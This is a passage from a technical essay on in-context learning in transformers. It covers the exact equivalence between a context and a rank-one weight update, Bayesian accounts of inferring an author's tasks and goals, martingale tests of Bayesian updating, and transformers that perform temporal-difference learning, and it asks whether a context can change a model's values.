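$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

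The changed matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, which is what the original matrix gives with the context. It leaves $(0, 1)$ unchanged.

This second property comes from choosing the smallest matrix. The matrix with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 7)$ also has rank one and also reproduces the context's effect on $(1, 0)$, but adding it to $W$ would turn $(0, 1)$ into $(0, 8)$. All the solutions give the same output for this query but can differ on other inputs, so the formula doesn't show that contexts leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged.

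### From one block to a language model

In a real transformer, the attention output is also added directly to the block's output, bypassing the MLP. Changing $W$ doesn't affect that path, so Dherin and colleagues also add $a_C - a$ to the MLP's final bias, which is the vector its last layer adds to every output. For a stack of blocks, they start at the bottom. Once the first changed block gives the right output for the query, the second receives the right input, so the same argument applies to it.

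They checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. At every block, the output of the original model with the context matched the output of the model with changed weights and no context to about $10^{-6}$. Since the equality is exact, the check mainly shows that rounding errors don't build up.

Llama, Gemma and many other current models have no bias at the end of the MLP, and their MLPs have two input matrices instead of one. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to these models. Each input matrix gets its own rank-one change. In a Llama-type block, a rank-one change to the MLP's last matrix then makes up for the path that skips the MLP. In a Gemma-type block, a change to the multipliers that rescale the MLP's output does so instead. The general condition is that the parameters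 at the MLP's entrance can compensate for any change of input, and that those at its exit can add any vector. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, also meet this condition. It fails if a block normalises the MLP's output to a fixed length and has no trainable multipliers, because the context's effect may then be too large for the MLP to supply. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, no real model is built this way.

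They tested the result on Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, using prompts such as a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They computed changed weights that should produce the same output without the prompt, and recomputed them for every token so that the weights also accounted for the output so far. With 32-bit numbers, the changed model always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. Agreement fell to 87.5% with the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, but a more stable update brought it back to 100%. With Falcon-7B, agreement was 100% in both formats.

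Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the original theorem to every position in the text, to blocks after the first, and to the usual arrangement in which a layer normalises its input before the MLP. If $f$ and $g$ are the complete inputs to the MLP without and with the context, the update is $W(g - f)f^\top / \lVert f \rVert^2$, which is the same formula with different vectors. They confirmed the result on a five-layer regression model.

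Neither the form of the update nor the layer it sits in shows what kind of change a context makes. Dherin and colleagues point out that the update's matrix part resembles the rank-one edits researchers use to insert facts into a model, and that its bias part resembles steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. These resemblances do not separate a change in beliefs from other changes, because both parts come from the same difference, $a_C - a$, and in a Llama-type block the second part is a matrix too. Goldwaser and colleagues note that the last block could in theory absorb the whole context, although this causes numerical trouble in practice. An update confined to the last block would give the same output as one spread over all the blocks, so the update's location does not show where the context had its effect.

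### Is the implicit update a form of learning?

Adding the context one token at a time gives a series of implicit updates, and Dherin and colleagues write each step of the series as gradient descent on a loss $L_i$, with a learning rate $h$. They also acknowledge that this is "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure" of the updates. If a step adds any matrix $G$ to $W$, we can define the loss

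$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\sum_{r,s} G_{rs} W_{rs}$$

whose gradient is $-G/h$. One gradient step on this loss adds $G$, whatever $G$ is. In the 2×2 case, with $h = 1$, the loss is minus the lower-left entry of $W$. It has no minimum, since the entry can grow forever, and nobody could write it down without already knowing the update. The squared error in the regression constructions is a more informative inner loss because the examples define it, and we can check whether the model reduces it. Dherin and colleagues do recover that squared error from their formula, but only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

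The theorem also holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so even a string of nonsense fed to such a network has an exact implicit update. Like the similarity scores that Deutch and colleagues found in untrained models, an implicit update is therefore not evidence that a network has learned something from its prompt, let alone that it has acquired a value.

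Evidence of learning has to come from the trained weights. Dherin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on linear regression and gave it examples one at a time. They compared its implicit updates with the changes that ordinary fine-tuning made to the same matrix on the same examples. The error fell in much the same way under both, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. The implicit updates also stabilized as the context grew. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time into a running memory, the formula still applied but the updates kept fluctuating. These results suggest that the updates track the task, but they come from small models trained on problems where the only thing to learn is a rule for predicting numbers.

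Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that their extension, which expresses a context as a weight change, doesn't imply that the transformer runs this learning procedure when it reads a prompt.

### A different update for every token

The vectors $a$ and $a_C$ both depend on the query, so the update does too. Suppose that in the 2×2 case the same context changes a second query's attention output from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$. The first update has no effect on vectors in the direction $(0, 1)$, so it can't reproduce this change.

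One fixed change, the matrix with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, works for both queries because it adds $(0, 1)$ to each. But suppose the context moves a third query from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, adding $(1, 0)$. The third query's starting vector is the sum of the other two, so any matrix that is right for them must add $(0, 2)$ to it. Therefore no fixed matrix is right for all three. The least-squares fit has 1/3 in every entry and adds $(1/3, 1/3)$ to the first query instead of $(0, 1)$.

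Chlon and Huang (2026) describe the same dependence in *When Thoughts Become Memory*. They express a transformer's cache, the key and value vectors it has stored from the context, without approximation as a weight change whose step sizes depend on the query.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tests a fixed rank-one update based on Dherin and colleagues' formula. The experiment used the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and adding seven. With sixteen examples in the prompt, the model was right 89% of the time. With the fixed update and no examples in the prompt, it was right 13% of the time. Most of its correct answers were capitals, and it got nothing right in translation or arithmetic. When gradient descent fitted a rank-one change in a single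 matrix to the same examples, accuracy reached 88%. So a fixed rank-one change can do these tasks, but this version of the formula didn't produce one that does. Skianis and Likas warn that a better implementation might do better.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, had more success by combining the updates for many tokens. They average the shifts in attention output and find the matrix that comes closest, in the least-squares sense, to doing the work of all the separate updates. They repeat this layer by layer over a set of examples. On Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, they compared the changed model without the instruction to the original model with it:

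| What the prompt supplied | Original model with prompt | Changed model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to add numbers | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Instruction to translate French words | 97.4% correct | 92.7% correct |
| Instruction to name capitals | 79.0% correct | 47.6% correct |
| Invented dictionary of 4 entries | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% correct | 91% correct |
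| Instruction to make toxic comments polite | 6.7% still toxic | 6.2% still toxic |

The dictionaries were new information, so storing them changes what a model takes to be true. The same procedure also handled the last instruction, which is closer to a norm. About 90% of the original comments were toxic, and the changed model removed toxicity as thoroughly as the prompted one, although its versions matched the reference rewrites less closely.

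This is some evidence that contexts can affect both what a model reports and how it behaves, but weak evidence about values. A model that rewrites rude comments politely is doing an assigned task, and nobody tested whether it preferred politeness when it had a choice. The changes were also brittle. Recall of the dictionaries dropped sharply when the questions followed a different template from the one used to compute the change.

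The averaging is also useful because we expect a value to influence many decisions, whereas the exact update changes with every token. If a context changes an agent's values, the updates for many queries should share something that affects how the agent ranks options. A change that affects only one query would look more like a quirk of that query.

### Whether the update reaches the evaluative computation

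Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that its values stay fixed, even if they are stored in those weights. The theorem shows that, for any one query, the model with the context behaves exactly like a model with different weights, and nothing in the proof confines the difference to the world model. Frozen weights fix how the model responds to each possible text, but its preferences can still depend on which text it has read.

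The proof also doesn't show that a context can change a model's values, even though training changes values by changing weights. Training can move any weight in any direction, while a context can only have the effects that the frozen attention layers can produce. The equivalence is also only between outputs for one token, which doesn't require the same internal organisation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a measured preference signal carried over much less well to a fine-tuned persona than to prompted personas.

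The 2×2 case shows what the question comes down to. Suppose a later part of the network reads a quantity off the vector by taking its dot product with a fixed direction $r$, which we call a readout. The context changes the vector from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. A readout along $(0, 1)$ goes from 0 to 1, and a readout along $(1, 0)$ stays at 1. In general, the readout changes by

$$r^\top \Delta W\, a = r^\top W (a_C - a)$$

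which is zero only if $r$ is perpendicular to the shift that the context causes. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that the update leaves $(0, 1)$ alone. That finding was about inputs along $(0, 1)$, whereas the readout concerns outputs, and $(0, 1)$ is exactly the direction in which the update adds something.

In the agent that buys supplies for a factory, the readout along $(0, 1)$ could represent how punctual supplier B is, and the one along $(1, 0)$ how much an on-time order from B is worth. The context would then have changed a belief and left the evaluation alone. If we swap the two labels, the context has changed the evaluation instead of the belief. The vectors, the update and the proof are identical in both cases, so we can't use the theorem to distinguish them. Which case applies depends on what training has made each direction represent and on how later layers use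 it.

Even a readout that tracks how good an option is may change because the agent's beliefs changed, rather than its values. For example, a readout of B's expected utility would rise if the agent merely came to think B more punctual. Stating the probabilities in the prompt, as in the test of the agent's choices, would show whether the readout changes for any other reason.

The argument also treats the readout as linear, but real evaluations pass through many more layers, so a shift that a linear readout would miss in one layer could still affect the evaluation in a later one. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the reverse correspondence, from weight changes to activation shifts, and notes that it is only a first-order approximation that may fail for large changes.

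In a real model, almost any context would move almost any evaluative readout a little. Activations have thousands of entries, and two randomly chosen directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A useful test would measure how far the evaluative readout moves compared with readouts of facts, and whether the movement is large enough to change what the model chooses.

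## In-context learning as Bayesian inference over hidden tasks and goals

The theorem about implicit updates describes the effect of a context as a change of weights, but we can also describe it as inference from evidence. A model learns in training what kinds of text there are, then uses the prompt as evidence about which kind it is reading. This account assumes no particular mechanism, so it could be true whether or not attention carries out gradient descent. It also bears directly on values, because a text is evidence about what its author wanted.

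### A prompt as evidence about a hidden task

Biographies usually give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicting the next word in many kinds of document does better if it works out early that it is reading a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning develops from this skill. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples indicate that the text pairs people with nationalities.

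In their theory, a hidden variable $\theta$ determines what sort of document a text is. Xie and colleagues call it a concept, and we call it a latent task. If the language model has learned its training distribution perfectly, it predicts the next output $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

This is an average of the predictions that would be right under each latent task, each weighted by the probability of that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$, where the prior $p(\theta)$ reflects how common the task was in training.

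The Bayesian account easily explains the prompts about capital cities, which were hard to explain as gradient descent. It only requires that "Lisbon: Portugal, Nairobi: Kenya" be more probable in a list of countries than in a list of languages. If each pair is ten times as probable in a list of countries, two pairs turn even odds into odds of 100 to 1 in favor of countries.

Prompts are strange documents, though, and Xie and colleagues' proof has to allow for this. A biography goes on from "German" to an occupation and not to another person's name, so the jump from one example to the next is improbable even under the right task $\theta^*$. They compare every other task with the right one by the average log-likelihood ratio over the $n$ examples:

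$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

Priors aside, the wrong task has $\exp(n\, r_n)$ times the weight of the right one. If $r_n$ settles at −0.5, this factor is about 0.007 after ten examples and approaches zero as more are added. Xie and colleagues prove that $r_n$ settles below zero when the tokens inside each example reveal more about the task than the jumps between examples obscure. Longer examples help because each contains more information but still adds only one jump. When $r_n$ settles below zero, the model's most probable answer converges to the right one, provided the latent task was among those in training.

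They tested the idea on small models and artificial text. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, from five concepts, each a different set of probabilities for moving between hidden states. Transformers trained on these documents learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with the length of each example. Models trained on only one concept or on random transitions did not learn in context. The models trained on all five concepts failed on prompts generated from five new ones. An LSTM, a recurrent network with no attention, did better than the transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and the longest prompts, it reached 96% accuracy, against 85% for the largest transformer. So inferring a latent task doesn't require the particular mechanism described in the attention constructions.

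Reordering the same four examples often changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This sensitivity is an argument against the view that in-context learning is gradient descent on a whole batch of examples, but it is less of a problem for the Bayesian account. Each token in the training documents depends on what came just before it, so Bayesian inference based on those documents need not treat the examples in a prompt as interchangeable.

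### Inferring an author's beliefs and goals

Most of the text that language models learn from exists because somebody believed something and wanted something. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, described this as a process in which a population supplies authors with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, each author forms an intention $I$ to communicate, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$:

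$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$

A language model receives only an author's words, but inferring the author's beliefs and goals helps it predict how the text will continue. For example, an author who has just written that rutabagas are sentient probably has other unusual beliefs, and a good prediction of the next sentence has to take them into account. Andreas claimed that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

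Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, 89% of the propositions it generated were A-type. The network's articles contradicted one another, so as a whole it modeled no consistent set of beliefs, but it could imitate an author who held one.

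For desires, Andreas used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one containing conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model must have been able to produce some right answers that it did not give by default.

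The prompts could have reduced truthful answers by changing the goal that the model attributed to the author, or by changing only the beliefs. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may sincerely try to tell the truth but have false beliefs. An author's words depend on both $B$ and $D$, so, as with an agent's choices, we usually can't tell from the output alone which of them the model has revised.

### How a fact can change the inferred goal

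In Andreas's formula, each author's beliefs and desires come from the population as a pair. If certain beliefs and desires tend to occur together, evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

Suppose a model is continuing the records of a factory's parts buyer. Supplier A's plant is either safe ($f_1$) or dangerous ($f_2$), and the buyer wants either the cheapest parts ($g_1$) or protection for the workers who make them ($g_2$). Suppose also that in the model's training data, people who wrote about dangerous plants mostly wanted to protect workers, perhaps because campaigners wrote most of the text about industrial accidents. The context now includes an injury report whose contents have a probability of 0.1 if the plant is safe and 0.9 if it is dangerous, whatever the buyer wants.

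| Fact and goal | Prior | Likelihood of the report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plant, wants low prices | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Safe plant, wants to protect workers | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous plant, wants low prices | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Dangerous plant, wants to protect workers | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.81 |

The products sum to 0.5, and dividing by this sum gives the posteriors. The probability that the author wants to protect workers was 0.5 before the report and is now 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, even though the report contains nothing about anyone's goals. The general formula shows why:

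$$P(g_2 \mid \text{report}) = \sum_f P(g_2 \mid f)\, P(f \mid \text{report}) = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$$

If all four combinations had a prior of 0.25 instead, $P(g_2 \mid f)$ would be 0.5 for both facts, and the report would leave the probability of $g_2$ at 0.5. Factual evidence therefore changes the inferred goal exactly when facts and goals are correlated in the prior. The numbers here are invented, and how strongly real models associate particular facts with particular goals is an empirical question. In a real document, the inclusion of an injury report would also be more direct evidence about the goal, since buyers who care about workers are more likely to include one.

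The change can carry over to decisions unrelated to supplier A. Suppose authors who want to protect workers place 90% of their other orders with suppliers certified as safe, and authors who want low prices place 10% there, whatever either group believes about A's plant. Before the report, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a certified order. Afterwards, it assigns 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

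This makes it harder to separate beliefs from values by stating the facts in the question. If we tell the model that A's plant is dangerous, the probability of $g_2$ is 0.9 whether or not the model has read the report, because the statement is also evidence about the author. The model's choices would then be the same with and without the report, and we would conclude that the report had changed only its beliefs about the plant. But when we don't state the facts, the report considerably changes the goal the model infers. To detect this, we have to ask about other suppliers and give their safety records, without mentioning supplier A's plant.

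### Evidence from persona questionnaires

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the Bayesian account to something closer to values. They gave models up to 128 example questionnaire answers that fit a persona, then measured how likely the model was to answer further questions in the same way. Three of the five personas in the main experiments had traits such as narcissism, and the other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning.

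They also applied a steering vector for each persona. In their theory, examples are evidence for the persona, and steering changes its prior. Both effects should then add up in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the persona divided by the probability of its absence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{1 - P(\text{persona})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and the other letters are constants fitted to each case. Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the probability of the persona's answer is 5% after one example, 12% after four, 50% after sixteen and 98% after sixty-four. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50% after four examples instead of sixteen. When the log-odds are near zero, a small change in $N$ or $m$ can change behaviour a lot.

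Llama-3.1-8B followed this pattern closely. Its probability of giving the persona's answer rose along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, and steering shifted the curve left or right. Bigelow and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.98 between the equation's predictions and the model's probabilities for steering strengths left out of the fit. This shows that the equation works across steering strengths for a persona included in the fit, but not that it could predict the curve for a new persona. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages over many prompts and treated each persona as either present or absent. For some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

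The term $N^{1-\alpha}$ also departs from textbook Bayesian inference. If the examples are independent given the persona, 64 of them should contain 64 times as much evidence as one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they count for only eight times as much. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount because earlier work had found that predictions improve along such a curve as context grows.

The main difficulty for our question is that the same equation can describe a change of preferences. In Helzner's model of choice, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to the difference in expected utility. If each example made the persona's answers a little more attractive to the model, the probabilities would follow the same S-shaped curve, and a steering vector that also made those answers more attractive would shift the curve in the same way. Bigelow and colleagues reasonably interpret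 the quantity on the left of their equation as a belief, but the equation would fit equally well if we called that quantity a preference.

### Do language models really update like Bayesians?

A Bayesian's expected future belief equals their present belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) expresses this as a rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the prior alone. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to make you more confident, you should already be more confident. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

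After the injury report in the buyer's records, the probability of $g_2$, that the author wants to protect workers, is 0.82. Suppose the model writes the author's next order and then reads it back. With probability 0.756 the order goes to a certified supplier, which raises the probability of $g_2$ to 0.976. With probability 0.244 it goes elsewhere, which lowers the probability to 0.336. The average is 0.756 × 0.976 + 0.244 × 0.336 = 0.82, the same as before the order. Text the model generates can therefore change what it infers about the author, but the average change is zero.

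In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used a version of this property as a test. In their example, 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have reported their results, and a company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results one by one. The order of the patients carries no information, so on average the model should make the same prediction for patient 100 as for patient 51. If the prediction drifts, the model is learning from results it generated itself.

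In the experiments, the models read a series of numbers or short descriptions of patients and continued it. For sequences of zeros and ones, Falck and colleagues gave the models 50 observations. Most models mostly passed when they generated 25 more values, though GPT-4 was the main exception. The models failed more often when they generated 100. In a test with 100 normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the descriptions of patients. As Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 received more data, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

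The results do rule out a Bayesian reasoner that is certain the order of the data doesn't matter. But a Bayesian reader of internet text shouldn't be certain of this. Someone typing a long series of zeros and ones may be making them up and alternating too often, or the list may end and other text begin. A reader who allows for these possibilities will make different predictions for the next item and the hundredth, and will fail the test without reasoning incorrectly. Falck and colleagues partly allowed for this by keeping most of the generated sequences short, since a model might leave the task with some small probability at each step. Failures on short sequences are therefore stronger evidence than failures on long ones.

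Applying the test to the inferred goal itself would be more informative. As a reader continues a text and reads its own continuations, its probability for a fixed fact about the text's author should stay the same on average, even if it expects the text to change course. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) runs a fairly similar test, checking whether a model's probabilities for its next action stay the same on average as it extends its own record of actions and rewards.

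Later work on ordinary questions found a milder problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one context. The answer probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. *Position* (2025), a paper about networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, similarly reports a slight initial drift that soon stops.

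However, the stable beliefs weren't necessarily accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when it answered directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the distribution from a long series of its answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when they started each series with five answers the model had given independently. They point out that passing the martingale test is necessary for being Bayesian but not sufficient, since a model could also pass by ignoring all evidence.

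### Which prior the model has

Another objection is that if the prior consists of the tasks in the training data, a Bayesian learner can recognise only those tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this with transformers trained on a limited number of linear rules.

For example, suppose the only rules in training were $y = x$ and $y = 2x$, with noise of variance 0.25, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6). A Bayesian whose prior contains just these two rules will choose $y = 2x$ as the better fit and predict 6 for the input 3. With a standard normal prior over all slopes, the best estimate of the slope is 15/5.25, or about 2.86, and the prediction is 8.6. This second method, called ridge regression, can learn a rule that was never in the training data.

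Raventós and colleagues trained models on rules with eight inputs. With up to about 64 different rules, the models behaved like a Bayesian who knows only the training rules, and they did badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, they became more like ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same rules changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, further training moved the models closer to the Bayesian, and above it, closer to ridge regression. Models above the threshold learned to solve new problems, but with slightly higher error on the training problems. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because it isn't the best strategy given the training distribution.

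Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replied that both strategies are Bayesian but have different priors. One prior contains only the tasks from training, and the other covers the whole distribution from which those tasks came. They described a trained model's prediction as a weighted average of the two:

$$h = P(M)\, M + P(G)\, G$$

Here $M$ is the memorising predictor and $G$ is the generalising one, and their weights depend on the amount and variety of training data. The memorising predictor usually fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. Simplicity therefore favours the generalising predictor early in training. The memorising predictor gradually takes over as data accumulate, which takes longer when there are more tasks.

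With three fitted parameters per setting, this theory predicted the outputs of transformers very well in three kinds of task, explaining 97% of the variation on average in linear regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier result. In one setting, where models estimate the mix of balls in an urn, even those trained on many different tasks moved slowly back towards memorising as training continued.

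They conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. If we can choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, we can call almost any sensible predictor Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because their theory also predicts behaviour under training conditions that they didn't use to fit it. But they only had to choose between two predictors in settings they had designed. Nobody can write down a large language model's prior over authors and goals, so the Bayesian account of such a model is much harder to refute.

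A model whose prior covers only what it has seen could take on only the goals of authors in its training data, while a model that generalises could also infer a goal that no author had, by combining familiar aims in a new way. Xie and colleagues' models, trained on five concepts, failed on new concepts, while those of Raventós and colleagues succeeded on new rules after training on tens of thousands. Large language models are trained on text by a vast number of authors, so they may also be able to infer unfamiliar goals.

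A context can even change the prior. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on contexts that began with 20 complete datasets, each from a different task, followed by a few examples of a new task. The model could use the first datasets to infer what tasks were typical. Its predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian method that estimated the prior from the same datasets. With different initial datasets, the same weights produced predictions that fit a different prior.

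This model was trained for the purpose, so we can't assume that ordinary language models do it equally well. If they do, how strongly they link facts to goals also depends on the context. In the buyer's case, the link would be weaker if the context included many records from people who knew about dangerous plants and still bought from them. The injury report would then have less effect on the inferred goal.

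### A belief about a goal, or a goal of the model's own

The obvious objection is that none of this is a change of values, because the 0.82 is a belief about the probability that somebody else wants to protect workers. A historian who concludes from a general's letters that the general wanted to prolong a war doesn't start wanting to prolong it too.

The objection is right whenever some other part of the model decides what to do with the inference. If a user asks what the author of the records wants, the model can answer that the author probably wants worker safety without becoming more inclined to protect workers. A purchasing agent that already aims to serve the author will order more from certified suppliers, but it will change its orders again if it learns that the author has changed their mind. The same applies when a model infers a user's values from their choices.

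The objection is weaker for a model that does nothing but predict text, if software carries out the orders it writes. The probability of each order is then

$$P(\text{order} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_g P(\text{order} \mid g, \text{context})\; P(g \mid \text{context})$$

so the inferred goal steers the system's choices much as a value would. Andreas makes a similar distinction about his toy network, which he says is not an A-type agent but can easily be made to act like one.

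Such a system still behaves somewhat differently from an agent that holds the goal. An agent that is unsure which of two ends matters more would normally weigh them and choose the option that does best overall. The predictor instead places 76% of its orders with certified suppliers and the rest elsewhere, as a random selection of authors would. Its own orders then become part of the context. After one certified order the probability of $g_2$ is 0.976, and after two it is 0.997. If the first order goes elsewhere, the probability drops to 0.336, and another such order lowers it to 0.05. The system may therefore come to pursue one goal consistently, partly because of chance in its first few orders. Andreas notes that a language model doesn't start with a commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each token it generates adds information about the speaker to the context.

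The difference is clearer when the evidence turns out to be false. Suppose that, before the model places any orders, somebody shows that the injury report was forged. A buyer who had come to care about workers would trust supplier A's plant again but still prefer certified suppliers elsewhere. For the predictor, the report no longer counts as evidence, so the probability of $g_2$ returns to 0.5 and only half of its orders go to certified suppliers. We could run this test on real models, but a model might keep relying on a retracted report simply because it handles retractions badly, so we would have to check that its beliefs about the plant had changed back.

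Andreas's definitions of belief and desire fit this test. A belief is a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. The predictor's inferred goal carries information about both, so it fits neither definition neatly. Human desires also depend on experience, so a desire shouldn't have to be completely independent of observations. It makes more sense to say that an inferred goal becomes more like a desire as new facts stop changing it while it continues to guide action.

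A model can reasonably be said to have an inferred goal, for the length of a context, if the goal steers the model's own actions, including in tasks where nobody has asked it to act for the author, and if the goal outlasts the facts that suggested it. If the model only describes the goal, or pursues it to serve somebody, it has a belief about a goal. The persona experiments don't show which of these they produced, because Bigelow and colleagues measured answers to more questions of the same kind, which a model could give by predicting how the persona would answer. Studies of a model's activations could address whether a persona prompt also changes its internal preferences.

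## Experiments with rewards given in the context

A context can contain scores as well as facts and examples. The agent that buys supplies for a factory might read a log of its past orders, with a score after each one, and then choose orders that earn more points. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, after the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If the agent starts pursuing points that it didn't pursue before, the log seems to have given it a new value.

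### The value function is a prediction

In reinforcement learning, the value function of a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$v(s) = E\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An estimate of $v(s)$ is a belief, not a want, because later rewards can prove it wrong.

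Temporal-difference learning corrects such estimates after every step. Suppose the purchasing agent has just placed an order, and its estimate for that state is 2. It receives a reward of 1 when the supplier confirms, and moves to a state with an estimate of 5. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, the temporal-difference error and the new estimate are

$$\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 3.5, \qquad 2 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 2.35$$

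The agent now expects more reward from placing an order of this kind. What counts as reward has not changed.

The estimate can also change because somebody redefines the reward. If the manager starts to deduct 5 points for the same confirmation, the error is −5 + 4.5 − 2 = −2.5, and the estimate falls to 1.75. The update rule works the same way for any reward, so we can't tell from a shift in the value function whether the world or the scoring has changed. The estimates also don't determine what the agent does. An agent could use them to pick the worst action, like the saboteur who had the same forecast of delays as a buyer. The rule for choosing between the estimates is part of the evaluative computation, while the estimates themselves are part of the world model.

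### Transformers that carry out the update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that layers of linear attention can perform temporal-difference learning on experience in the context. Each token holds a description $\phi_j$ of a state, a discounted description of the state that followed, and the reward $R_{j+1}$ received in between. The estimate for a state is $w^\top\phi$, and each layer has the effect of one update:

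$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j}\big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j\big)\,\phi_j$$

As in the regression constructions, each layer changes only one part of every token, here the reward, replacing it with the remaining error. If a state gives a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself, its total discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With a step size of 1, the estimates of this total after the first three layers are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so each layer in effect adds the reward from one step further ahead. The update isn't quite gradient descent on prediction error, because the target includes the learner's own estimate for the next state, which the update treats as fixed.

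Wang and colleagues then trained a three-layer model on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, with good estimates as the only objective, and its weights came to match the construction apart from scale. The model did not learn the method when the tasks were too similar, for instance when every task used the same state descriptions. For a single layer, their theory shows that training preserves weights of roughly the right form, but not that training produces them.

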